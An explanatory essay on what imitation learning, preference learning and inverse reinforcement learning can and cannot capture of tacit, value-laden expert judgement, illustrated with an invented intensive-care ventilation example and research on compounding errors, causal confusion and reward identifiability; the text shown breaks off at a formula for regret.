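# What AI can learn about expert judgement from demonstrations and human preferences

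## What tacit, value-laden judgement is and how machines are taught it

Expert judgement is the ability to decide well when written rules do not settle the question. A doctor uses it to decide whether a frail patient should go on a ventilator, and a physicist uses it to decide whether an odd paper deserves a second reading. AI developers want machines to do some of this work, and teach them mainly in two ways. They train a machine to imitate records of what experts did, or they ask people which of two answers is better and train the machine to give answers like the preferred ones.

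In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), the sociologist Harry Collins recounts how programmers interviewed specialists during the expert-systems boom of the 1980s and 1990s and tried to write their knowledge into code. The resulting programs followed rules mechanically and did badly at things insiders grasp without a rule, such as when breaking a rule is legitimate. Neural networks learn from examples instead, so experts don't have to explain what they know. But an example contains only a situation and a choice, without the reason for the choice. This omission matters most when the expert could not have stated the reason anyway, or when the reason depends on values that another expert might not share.

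### Knowing more than one can tell

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi summed up the idea as "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier essay, *Tacit Knowing* (1962), discusses it at more length. A cyclist can ride well with an entirely wrong theory of how bicycles stay up. Most people can recognise a friend at a glance, though any description they could give would also fit many strangers. Medical students learn lists of symptoms from textbooks, but the lists are useless to them until they learn to apply them at the bedside.

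Polanyi's explanation rests on two kinds of awareness. A person attends to a whole, such as a face or a disease, by relying on many small cues, and is aware of the cues only through the whole they form. Attending to the cues themselves disrupts the performance, as when a batsman looks at the bat and misses the ball. As evidence, Polanyi cited experiments in which psychologists flashed nonsense syllables at people and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. Polanyi conceded that such studies covered only a narrow part of the field, but they do show that people can tell things apart reliably while being mistaken about which cues they are using.

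People can teach skills that they cannot fully put into words. Polanyi argues that a teacher who points at examples leaves a gap, which the pupil has to bridge by intelligent effort. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher was unable to say. A machine that learns from examples faces the same gap, with no guarantee that it will reach the expert's understanding.

"Cannot tell" covers several different obstacles, and Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, sorted them into three kinds:

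- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge is what a body can do without its owner being able to say how, like balancing on a bicycle.
- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, like the rules of a language, and individuals draw on it by living among others.

Relational knowledge stays unspoken for quite shallow reasons. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a later reply to reviewers, Collins mentions secrecy and experts who do not realise what the listener needs to hear. He argues that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle become explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". In practice, the three kinds are mostly mixed. On Collins's analysis, machines can take over much of a master baker's work, but judging how far a finished loaf may depart from the ideal depends on what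 a community of bakers and eaters will accept.

The philosophical critique *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disputes these distinctions. It discusses Polanyi's formula for staying upright on a bicycle, which is to steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human rides by that formula, but a robot might, and Collins concluded that this part of cycling is "not quite so tacit after all". The critique objects that a robot's success doesn't change what a human cyclist knows, and that Collins has shifted from describing knowledge to describing a task. The objection seems right, and it matters here because a machine can do an expert's task without having acquired the expert's way of judging.

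Collective knowledge is the hardest kind to find in a record. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) return to a small survey in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a competently written paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. The physicists recognised it as fringe work and left it alone. A log of their behaviour would show only that they had not read it. Their reasons included tacit aspects of style, a journal they had never heard of, and a closed circle of authors citing one another. Collins and Thorne remark that a citation index could conceivably formalise the last of these, but that it is hard to know where to set the threshold. Collins added a reason the physicists had not reported, which was that years of training had steered their attention towards some journals and away from others.

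Collins and Thorne argue that such judgement forms mostly in talk within closed groups, and that language models, trained largely on writing, cannot access this talk or do not at present. Their argument is about where the knowledge comes from, and only experiments on models can show how much of it still ends up in text.

Stuart Dreyfus, an applied mathematician, and his brother Hubert, a philosopher, developed a five-stage model of how people become experts. *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition* (Dreyfus, 2004) illustrates it with driving and chess. A novice driver follows rules about features anyone can recognise, such as shifting gear when the speedometer reads 10. An advanced beginner also uses cues that only experience teaches, like the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver has too many cues to consider, so chooses a plan that determines which ones matter. A proficient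 driver no longer has to choose what to attend to and feels that the car is taking a curve too fast, but must still work out whether to brake. An expert lifts their foot off the accelerator without having to work it out. On this account, experience has taught the expert to divide situations that look alike into ever finer classes, each with its own response, and the expert no longer uses the rules of the early stages.

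The support for this is mostly careful description of what skilled action feels like. Dreyfus also reports a trial in which Julio Kaplan, an international chess master, added up numbers read aloud at about one a second while playing at five seconds a move, and still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. But this was one player, and fast play is where intuition should show up most. How much experts deliberate at other times is disputed. Gobet (2018) described the Dreyfus expert as someone who neither searches through options nor thinks analytically. Stuart Dreyfus and the philosopher B. Scot Rousse objected that this missed what the theory says about unusual situations. In *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition*, Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) allow that experts deliberate, but in a different way from a beginner's calculation. They also note that people often have an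 intuitive sense of a situation but cannot explain it, such as experienced cooks who struggle to break a familiar dish into steps.

### When a judgement depends on values

Peterson (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions on Expertise*, offers a practical test drawn from training experts in fields such as medicine and law enforcement. If people could easily put the knowledge behind a performance into words, anyone could follow a checklist and nobody would need the expert. The test works well for tacit knowledge, but it does not identify value-laden judgements, which depend on what matters and how much, as well as on facts. People can write such a judgement down in full and still disagree about it.

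Philosophers of science have used "value-laden" loosely, and Ward, in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, separates four meanings. Values may justify a choice or motivate it. Somebody's values may also causally influence the choice, even without the chooser knowing, or the choice may help or harm something people value. Ward illustrates the first two meanings with Peter, who becomes a vegetarian. Lower carbon emissions and less animal suffering would both justify his decision, but he makes it to fit in with vegetarian friends. An observer who saw only his meals could not tell which of these considerations motivated him.

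Values can also enter judgements that look purely factual. Ward discusses a long-standing argument that evidence alone never fixes how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, so the threshold has to depend on how bad a mistake would be. Critics reply that a scientist could toss a coin instead. That would take values out of the scientist's motives, but a mistake would harm people just as much.

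People who name the same value can still disagree about it. *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, by Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues, distinguishes how people interpret a value, how they act on it, and how they rank it against others. Fairness, for example, may mean doing the most for the worst-off or treating like cases alike. Someone who accepts the first meaning still has to act on it differently in different fields. In lending, the priority is to avoid approving loans that people cannot repay, and in medicine it is to avoid missing a diagnosis.

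A judgement can be tacit without being value-laden. A taxonomist may need years of practice to identify an insect's species, and may be unable to explain how they recognise it, but the answer is right or wrong regardless of anyone's values. Intensive care has an example of a value-laden judgement whose values are written down. In 2015 five professional societies published a joint statement on disputed requests for treatment. Kon and colleagues report that it defines a "futile" treatment as one that cannot achieve the intended physiological goal, which is a question of fact. Guideline Central's *Requests for Potentially Inappropriate Treatments In Intensive Care Units* (2015) defines a "potentially inappropriate" treatment as one that has at least some chance of doing what the patient wants, but that clinicians believe competing ethical considerations justify withholding. The American Thoracic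 Society's *Managing Requests for Inappropriate Therapies* sets out the procedure as a chart of yes-or-no questions. Anyone can read and dispute the published values, but applying the chart to a particular patient still takes skill gained through practice. The judgements that are hardest to teach tend to be both tacit and value-laden.

### How machines learn from experts' choices

A *demonstration* is a record of what an expert did in a given situation. In *imitation learning*, developers use demonstrations to train a *policy*, which is any rule, written or learned, that maps situations to actions. For example, a hospital might use thousands of past cases, each pairing a patient's chart with the doctor's decision, to train a policy that takes in a new chart and returns a decision.

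The other method starts from a *preference comparison*, in which a person sees two answers or behaviours and picks the better one. The comparisons are used to estimate a *reward function*, which represents what someone wants by scoring how good outcomes or actions are. Nobody can write down the reward function for good medical advice, so developers estimate it by training a *reward model* on many comparisons until it gives higher scores to the answers people preferred. The model can then score answers that nobody has rated. Arzberger and colleagues describe the usual sequence for language models, in which developers collect the comparisons, fit the reward model, then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who compare the answers are often hired crowdworkers rather than experts in the subject.

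Both methods suit tacit knowledge because they ask people only to act or to choose, but this also gives them a shared weakness. Yuan (2026) argues in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour* that demonstrations and preferences may reveal what an expert chooses, but similar actions can come from different reasoning, and experts in similar circumstances can reach different judgements. The paper proposes a conceptual framework and reports no experiment, so it cannot show how often this causes problems.

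### Three meanings of "capturing" a judgement

In this invented example, which is simpler than any real ward, two intensive-care doctors decline to ventilate certain frail patients. The prognosis doctor declines because the patients are unlikely to survive, and the consent doctor because they have refused ventilation. In the recorded cases, every patient who was unlikely to survive had refused ventilation, and every patient who was likely to survive wanted it.

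| | Patient refuses ventilation | Patient wants ventilation |
|---|---|---|
| **Survival unlikely** | Recorded: both doctors decline | No records. The prognosis doctor would decline; the consent doctor would ventilate |
| **Survival likely** | No records. The prognosis doctor would ventilate; the consent doctor would decline | Recorded: both doctors ventilate |

Both doctors' judgements are value-laden. One gives weight to the patient's wishes, and the other has to decide whether a one in twenty chance is too slim to justify the burden of treatment, or only a one in a hundred chance. Their judgements are probably also partly tacit, because they depend on how each doctor reads a patient's condition at the bedside.

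If a developer trains a policy on these records, the claim that the policy has captured the doctors' judgement could mean three different things.

The weakest claim is that the policy predicts the expert's choice in familiar cases, which is easy here. The policy could decline when survival is unlikely, when the patient refuses, only when both hold, or when either does. All four rules match every record, and a million more records from the same two cells of the table would not help distinguish between them. Comparisons limited to these cases would not help either, because both doctors would prefer the same answer each time.

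The doctors' records don't support the stronger claim that the policy chooses as the expert would in new kinds of case. Those cases fall in the empty cells, where the four rules give four different patterns of decision. When a patient who is unlikely to survive asks for a ventilator, what the policy does will depend on features of the training method, not on anything the doctors recorded. Theorists have proved more generally that behaviour alone does not determine the goals behind it.

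The strongest claim is that the policy chooses for the expert's reasons. This means that its decision depends on the same considerations as the expert's, so it changes when those considerations change and stays the same when only something irrelevant changes. The claim need not imply that the machine has understanding or conscious motives. In Ward's terms, the relevant reasons are the ones that actually move the expert, which may differ from the reasons that would best justify the choice and from the ones the expert gives when asked.

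Good performance does not establish this third claim, as the history of chess illustrates. Hubert Dreyfus held that grandmasters see the board as a whole, in a way they cannot fully explain, and predicted that no computer would beat one. Collins recounts that computers did so by calculating further down the tree of possible moves and estimating the strength of the positions they reached. This difference in method hardly matters in chess, because the rules define winning, but no such rules define the right decision about ventilation. A policy that had learned to decline ventilation whenever the patient is old would agree with the prognosis doctor in all four cells for as long as old patients were the ones unlikely to survive. It would then wrongly decline ventilation for a robust ninety-year-old who was likely to survive.

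## Copying what experts do

Researchers took up imitation partly because experts could not explain how they made their judgements. In the mid-1990s Michie, in *Problem Decomposition and the Learning of Skills*, retold the case of a loan officer who happily discussed particular clients but was reluctant to generalise. Chess masters in an endgame study could list the features they needed to judge a position, but not how they combined them. Researchers could instead record what such people did and leave the generalising to a program. *Behavioural Cloning*, a project description from the University of New South Wales, presents this as a way to capture "subcognitive skills". A computer logs each action and the situation that prompted it, and a learning program turns the log into rules. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, reported that the early clones were brittle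 and hard to understand. Neural networks have since largely replaced the rules, but the records still pair situations with actions.

### From records to a policy

Behavioural cloning is the simplest form of imitation learning: the policy learns to predict the expert's action from the situation. It is usually a neural network that takes in a situation, such as a patient's chart, and returns a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to make this penalty, summed over all the records, as small as possible:

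penalty = −Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

Here π(*a* | *s*) is the probability the policy gave to the action *a* that the expert took in situation *s*. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6, so the loss is largest when the policy gives the expert's action a very low probability. After training, the developer keeps the policy's numbers fixed. For a new chart, the policy then returns the most probable action or draws one at random according to the probabilities.

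The policy with the smallest penalty is the one that gives the records the highest probability. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that language models learn to predict text with the same objective. Fine-tuning a language model on experts' answers is therefore behavioural cloning too. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the same formula for robots. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, describe cloning as learning how an expert acts, in contrast to methods that try to infer why.

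The example of the two doctors shows the problem with ignoring the "why". Suppose the hospital has 100 records, 50 from each filled cell of the table. A policy that follows the prognosis doctor and gives probability 0.99 to every recorded decision has a penalty of about 1.0. A policy that follows the consent doctor with the same confidence has exactly the same penalty. The sum contains no term for a patient who is unlikely to survive but wants ventilation, so what the policy does with such a patient doesn't affect its penalty in training.

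Something other than the data then determines the policy's output, and we can work out what it is for a very simple learner such as logistic regression. Logistic regression gives each chart entry a weight, adds up the weighted entries and converts the total into a probability. If we code "survival unlikely" and "refuses" as +1 and their opposites as −1, and start both weights at zero, training always changes both weights by the same amount because the two entries are identical in every record. For a patient who is unlikely to survive but wants ventilation, the weighted entries cancel out and the policy returns 50 per cent.

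If survival is coded as +10 or −10 instead, its weight grows ten times as fast and multiplies an entry ten times as large, so survival outweighs the patient's wishes by a hundred to one. The policy then makes the same choice as the prognosis doctor because of the units on a form. Larger networks have similar tendencies, which researchers call inductive biases, but they are much harder to predict.

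### Small mistakes that add up

Mistakes in copying an expert can compound when each decision affects the next. A doctor managing a ventilated patient makes a long series of adjustments, and each changes the patient's condition. After a mistake, the copy may face a situation that the expert never got into and so never recorded, which makes another mistake more likely. A copy that erred 1 per cent of the time would average half a mistake in 50 decisions if each concerned a new patient, but it could make more when treating one patient throughout. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that compounding errors can make the gap between the copy's performance and the expert's grow with the square of the task's length.

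If a task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy's average error rate is ε in the situations the expert meets, then the copy's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most *T*²ε. With ε = 0.01 and *T* = 50, the bound is 25, half the largest possible total penalty.

A copy of an expert can average a 1 per cent error rate over 50 steps by being wrong half the time on the first step and never wrong later on the expert's path. If a wrong first step ruins all 50, the copy loses an average of 0.5 × 50 = 25 steps per run. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman et al., 2020) describes a milder case, in which the chance of a first error is the same at every step and everything after it is lost. With a 1 per cent chance at each of 50 steps, the average loss is about 11 steps.

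Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy, DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"):

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the records, retrain on everything, and repeat.

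They proved that the extra cost is then at most *uT*ε plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate of the best available policy on the situations collected, and *u* is the largest extra cost that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1 and the same numbers as before, the main term falls from 25 to 0.5.

The guarantee assumes that the expert will answer questions over many rounds, that some policy the learner can represent matches the expert well across all the collected situations, and that mistakes are recoverable. If a single error can ruin everything, as some medical errors can, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

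Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space. Training on more of the human expert's laps did not reduce falls, because the laps were all alike and included no recoveries from mistakes. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart never fell off. In a Mario game, a model trained only on the expert's own play often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching them, so its play included no examples of getting unstuck.

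DAgger is still a standard remedy in robotics, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) notes, but theorists have revised their view of when it is needed. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that in the worst case even a learner that can question the expert does no better than plain cloning. Foster and colleagues then showed that the number of demonstrations plain cloning needs can grow in proportion to the task's length instead of its square, and that questioning the expert then brings no general improvement. Their result assumes that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, that the learner can represent the expert's policy exactly, and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, as neural networks usually do.

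Foster and colleagues base their proof on whole runs instead of single steps. The copy and the expert face the same situations until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. A copy that rarely departs from the expert anywhere in a full demonstration will therefore rarely go wrong when it acts alone. This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's bound, which starts from a given error rate per step rather than a number of demonstrations. In tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the expert's score and the copy's, scaled for task length, did not grow as the task got longer. However, if the expert varies its actions in the same situation, the gap can still grow quadratically with task length in the worst case.

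Human experts vary, and they make mistakes. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, studied a learner that has to match what an expert would achieve without mistakes, using demonstrations that contain them. Plain cloning can then need a number of demonstrations that grows exponentially with the task's length. Roughly, if the expert makes a mistake on 10 per cent of steps, only about one 50-step run in 200 is free of mistakes. If the learner can ask the same error-prone expert about situations the learner itself reaches, the requirement grows only polynomially. The theory agreed with experiments in which language models learned arithmetic and school mathematics from deliberately noisy teachers. The main proofs assume that the learner knows how often the expert makes mistakes and of what kind, which nobody would know about a doctor.

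Robot movements are a further difficulty because a copied movement is usually slightly off rather than right or wrong. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that if a policy uses only the current state, its error can double with each step. Predicting the expert's action from a state several steps back slows this growth, if the policy can still imitate the expert closely. Over 20 steps, a five-step delay reduces the growth factor from about a million to about 1,300.

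### Copying the wrong cue

Information about the past can also make a copy worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two copies of the same driver. One receives an image of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same image with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions well. But the dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the copy that receives the full image learns to brake when the light is on. This rule matches the recordings because a driver who is braking usually keeps braking. When the copy drives, the light stays off until the copy brakes, so the copy fails to brake for a pedestrian.

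Hospital charts could easily include the effects of the decisions a policy is trained to predict. If a doctor who decides against ventilation then orders palliative care, a policy trained on charts that include the order will predict the doctor's decisions very accurately. But it will be useless when the decision has not yet been made, because the chart won't contain the order.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The copy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than the copy without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove worse, averaging 6.49 collisions against 3.38 and needing 2.94 interventions against 1.30. The collision counts varied widely, but it also drove less far, 145 against 269. Choosing the copy that better predicted the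 expert's records would therefore have selected the worse driver. This is compatible with the newer proof about robot movements, probably because a state from several steps back contains less information about the expert's most recent action.

They fix this in two stages. First they train one network on randomly chosen subsets of its inputs, so it contains a candidate policy for every subset. Then they look for the subset that works, either by letting candidates act and comparing their scores, or by asking the expert about the situations where the candidates disagree most.

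De Haan and colleagues tested both methods, comparing scores and asking the expert, on simple control tasks after adding the previous action to the input as a false cue. In MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, and Hopper, a one-legged robot, comparing scores closed most of the performance gap with a copy that lacked the false cue within tens of attempts. Asking the expert closed part of the gap and took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds for similar results in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper. In the Atari games, comparing scores still worked but asking the expert did not, which de Haan and colleagues say is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for the score.

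Only the less reliable version of the fix is available for value-laden judgements, such as decisions about ventilation, because nobody has a way to score them as a game is scored.

Recent robot policies still suffer from causal confusion. In *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), robots that should have packed a burger and then fries went straight to the fries. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) calls the problem a "standing hazard" of imitation learning. It finds that researchers have needed a separate fix for each form of it, and that no one has shown any of these fixes to work on another form. Questioning the expert remains the general remedy, but it is expensive.

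### Information the expert had and the record lacks

A cue can also be missing from the input altogether. Suppose a doctor ventilates patients who seem determined to live and declines for those who seem resigned, and the chart says nothing about a patient's manner. Among patients with identical charts, 70 per cent seemed determined. The copy that best fits the records gives every one of them a 70 per cent chance of ventilation. In general, where θ stands for the hidden fact, it learns an average:

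π(*a* | *s*) = Σ *P*(*a* | *s*, θ) *P*(θ | *s*), summed over the possible values of θ

The doctor never treated anyone according to that average. If the copy always takes the more probable action, it ventilates all of these patients and differs from the doctor's decision for 30 per cent of them. If it instead chooses at random, ventilating with 70 per cent probability, it differs for 42 per cent. More charts will only make the 70 per cent figure more exact. *Causal Imitability Under Context-Specific Independence Relations* (2023) gives a driving example in which imitation is impossible because the learner has no access to the speed limit.

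A developer might ask the doctor which cues to add to the chart. If the doctor's knowledge is tacit, the answer may be wrong. This happened in the shock experiments Polanyi described, where people responded to the right syllables but named the wrong ones.

A fact hidden from the model can do more harm over a series of decisions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. A model trained on records of the expert's choices, without the prize's location, correctly gives each box a probability of one half. Suppose it then picks box 1 at random. In the records, the prize was always in box 1 when the expert chose it. If the model treats its own choice like the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, though the real chance is still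 one half.

The same could happen on the ward. In the doctor's records, a morning decision to hold back treatment was evidence that the patient seemed resigned. When the copy makes that decision, more or less by chance, the decision enters the chart and makes the copy more likely to hold back treatment again in the afternoon, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrated the effect with five slot machines, one of which paid out more often than the others. The simulated expert knew which one and usually chose it. In three runs of 20 rounds, a model that treated its own past choices as evidence of which machine was best settled on the best machine once and mostly played a poor one in the other two. When the model learned only from the payouts, it moved towards the best machine in all three runs.

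The correction requires a causal model that includes the hidden fact. A developer can also train the learner to make the correction by having an informed expert respond to situations the learner has produced, much as in DAgger. Recorded demonstrations alone are not enough in general, no matter how many there are or how large the network is. The effect should be small where observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

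Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, show how much a causal model can help a learner copy an expert. Their expert steers a simulated ant-like robot through a maze and knows which way it is facing. The learner has only a compass, which gusts of wind disturb. In the demonstrations the compass reading correlates with the expert's turns, partly because the wind affects both, so a learner that relies on the compass steers into walls when the wind changes. Ordinary imitation methods almost never reached the goal. The new methods use a diagram of causes and effects to identify which inputs to drop, in this case the compass. Across all the tasks, they reached about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate on average. Dropping the compass worked because the robot's position and movements still carried enough information to navigate by. Somebody also had to supply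 the diagram, which is difficult when the expert cannot say what their judgement depends on.

### What more records and more questions can repair

More records of the usual kind reduce errors in familiar situations, but they cannot fill the empty cells in the doctors' table. Those cells can be filled by asking a doctor whether they would ventilate a patient who is unlikely to survive and wants ventilation, and whether they would ventilate one who is likely to survive and refuses it. Each of the four rules that fit the records gives a different pair of answers, so the doctor's answers show which rule they follow, if the doctor would act as they say.

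A developer using DAgger would not necessarily ask either question. DAgger collects situations that the policy gets into, and a policy that decides about ventilation does not influence which patients arrive. The developer has to invent the cases, and must already suspect which considerations that usually occur together might occur separately. A chart with 20 yes-or-no entries has over a million possible combinations. De Haan and colleagues kept their search manageable by assuming that each input contributes separately to how well a candidate policy performs. That assumption may not hold for a doctor who weighs a patient's wishes differently when the prognosis is hopeless.

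Asking doctors about invented cases on paper also fails to show how they respond to a patient's manner. The doctor sees only the chart, as the copy does, so the answer may differ from what the doctor would do at the bedside. An expert who knows the hidden fact can correct a copy that treats its own actions as evidence, but the copy still has to discover that fact from what happens after it acts. If it must make a single irreversible decision, it has no chance to do so, and the only solution is to add the missing cue to the record.

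Asking the expert again also doesn't help when the expert is consistently wrong. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* that imitation reproduces an expert's mistakes and cannot improve on them without a reward or some other correction. Their method learns from rewards as well as from the expert. For a value-laden judgement, somebody would first have to decide what to reward.

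## Inferring what experts want from what they do

A policy that only copies an expert's decisions cannot adjust when circumstances change. Suppose a new drug makes survival likely for some of the frail patients whom the prognosis doctor used to keep off the ventilator. A policy trained on the old records will still keep them off it. A system with the doctor's goal, such as sparing patients a burdensome treatment that will probably fail, could work out that the drug changes the decision. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover such a goal, as a reward function, from a record of someone's actions.

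Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that developers often prefer a reward function to a copy of the expert's behaviour when a machine has to outperform people, work in new surroundings or be open to inspection. A reward function is also usually much shorter than the policy it leads to. It must reflect the expert's real goals if a developer wants to know what the expert values, but not if the developer only wants a better imitator, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

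### A model of how goals lead to actions

To work backwards from actions to goals, a learner has to assume something about how people get from one to the other. The simplest assumption is that experts always take the best available action, but then a single slip contradicts the model. Many methods instead assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they may take any action but are more likely to take a better one. The usual formula is:

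P(*a* | *s*) = exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β*Q*(*s*, *a*′)), summed over all available actions *a*′

Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s* and acting as well as possible from then on. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward keeps 90 per cent of its value if it comes one step later and 81 per cent after two steps. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always choosing the best action when β is very high.

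A learning program starts with a candidate reward function, calculates *Q* for each action, and uses the formula to find how probable the recorded actions would have been. It then adjusts the reward function to make them more probable. For example, if a doctor can either ventilate or not, and ventilates 88 of 100 similar patients, β times the difference in *Q* between the two actions is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. If the doctor ventilates 73 of them, it is about 1.

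The formula treats every departure from the best action as a random slip, which can be quite wrong. The doctor who ventilated 70 per cent of patients with identical charts made no slips, because each decision depended on how determined the patient seemed. Someone applying the formula would conclude that this doctor mildly favoured ventilation and was often mistaken.

The forum post *Data for IRL* reports a similar failure in a simulated world where an agent had to fetch a key to open a chest and collect a reward. When the record left out whether the agent was holding the key, a standard program wrongly inferred some reward along the route. A variant of the program did much better on this example, but missing information remains a general problem.

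### Rescaling and too few environments

Even with a correct model of the person and a complete record, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes which policies are best. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which come from subtracting 1 from each and dividing by 3.

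Under noisy rationality, the data determine only the product of β and the rewards. A doctor with strong preferences who often makes mistakes can therefore look the same as a doctor with weak preferences who rarely does. This means we can't use the inferred rewards to tell which of two doctors cares more, though it doesn't affect predictions of what either would choose.

A more serious ambiguity arises when the expert never faces a choice that would distinguish one goal from another. The two intensive-care doctors are an example, because no patient in their records had a prognosis that supported one decision and wishes that supported another. Amin and Singh show how to resolve this ambiguity for a rational agent. Each observed choice implies that the agent valued the chosen action at least as much as any alternative, which rules out some reward functions. A learner that can change the environment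 can rule out more by observing the agent's new choices. For example, an experimenter might move the walls of a maze to see which way a mouse then goes.

Amin and Singh prove that a learner who can choose any environment with the same states and actions needs only a small, logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function, apart from its units. If the learner has to pick from a fixed list of environments, choosing the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible plan. However, no experiment can rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because an indifferent agent could behave in any way.

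A hospital cannot rearrange its patients to create new test environments, so a developer will often have records from only one. Skalse and Abate show that for a noisily rational person, the remaining ambiguity about what the person wants is harmless if the machine works in that same environment. The ambiguity can matter a great deal in other environments.

A hypothetical surgeon must choose between comfort care, worth 7, and an operation with a 50 per cent chance of recovery. The surgeon may value recovery at 10 and death at 0, which makes the operation worth 5 on average. Or the surgeon may value having tried, which makes the operation worth 5 whatever the outcome. Both explanations predict exactly the same choices, including how often the surgeon picks the lower-valued option by mistake. But if a new technique raises the chance of recovery to 90 per cent, the operation is worth 9 under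 the first explanation and still 5 under the second, so the surgeon would operate only if the first is correct.

Skalse and Abate prove that any change in the environment, however small, can cause this problem, because very large rewards can cancel out. Suppose recovery is worth 1,000,005 and death −999,995. At even odds the operation is again worth 5, but at a 51 per cent chance of recovery it is worth 20,005. These values are implausible for a surgeon, but ruling them out requires either observations from another environment or a prior belief about what surgeons care about.

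### When the expert may be wrong

So far we have assumed that the expert is rational apart from random slips. Now suppose the prognosis doctor consistently declines to ventilate patients who have a one in twenty chance of survival. The doctor may judge the chance correctly and think it too slim to justify the burden. Or the doctor may think a one in twenty chance is worth trying for, but mistakenly believe these patients have only a one in a hundred chance. A machine that served the doctor's goals should decline to ventilate in the first case but ventilate in the second.

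Armstrong and Mindermann study this problem in general. They split a person into two parts, a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*. The planner is whatever turns goals into actions, including biases, mistakes and limited skill. The person's policy is then

π = *p*(*R*)

and the learner has to work out both parts from π alone. They make the learner's task as easy as possible by assuming that it already knows π perfectly, so it can predict what the person would do in every situation. In the doctors' table, this amounts to filling in the empty cells.

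"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, which is to choose the planner that produces the policy whatever reward function it receives. A doctor's complete behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting patients to live, wanting them to die or wanting something unrelated to medicine, if nothing limits how badly the doctor may plan.

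Three possible explanations are especially simple. Suppose the prognosis doctor always ventilates patients who are likely to survive and never ventilates those who are unlikely to.

| Assumed planner | Assumed reward function | What a machine maximising that reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: makes these decisions whatever the reward | 0 for every decision | Anything, because all decisions score the same |
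| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each decision the doctor makes, 0 for the alternative | Copy the doctor, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each decision the doctor makes, 0 for the alternative | The opposite of what the doctor does |

All three explanations fit the doctor's behaviour perfectly. Under the greedy explanation, everything the doctor does is exactly what the doctor wants, so inverse reinforcement learning becomes imitation again. The anti-greedy explanation is much more dangerous, because a machine that adopted it would ventilate patients who are unlikely to survive and withhold ventilation from those who are likely to.

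How much could go wrong if a machine acted without knowing which explanation is right? Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by *regret*, the reward that a person loses because the machine follows its own policy instead of the best one for that person:

Reg(π, *R*) = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*^π(*R*)

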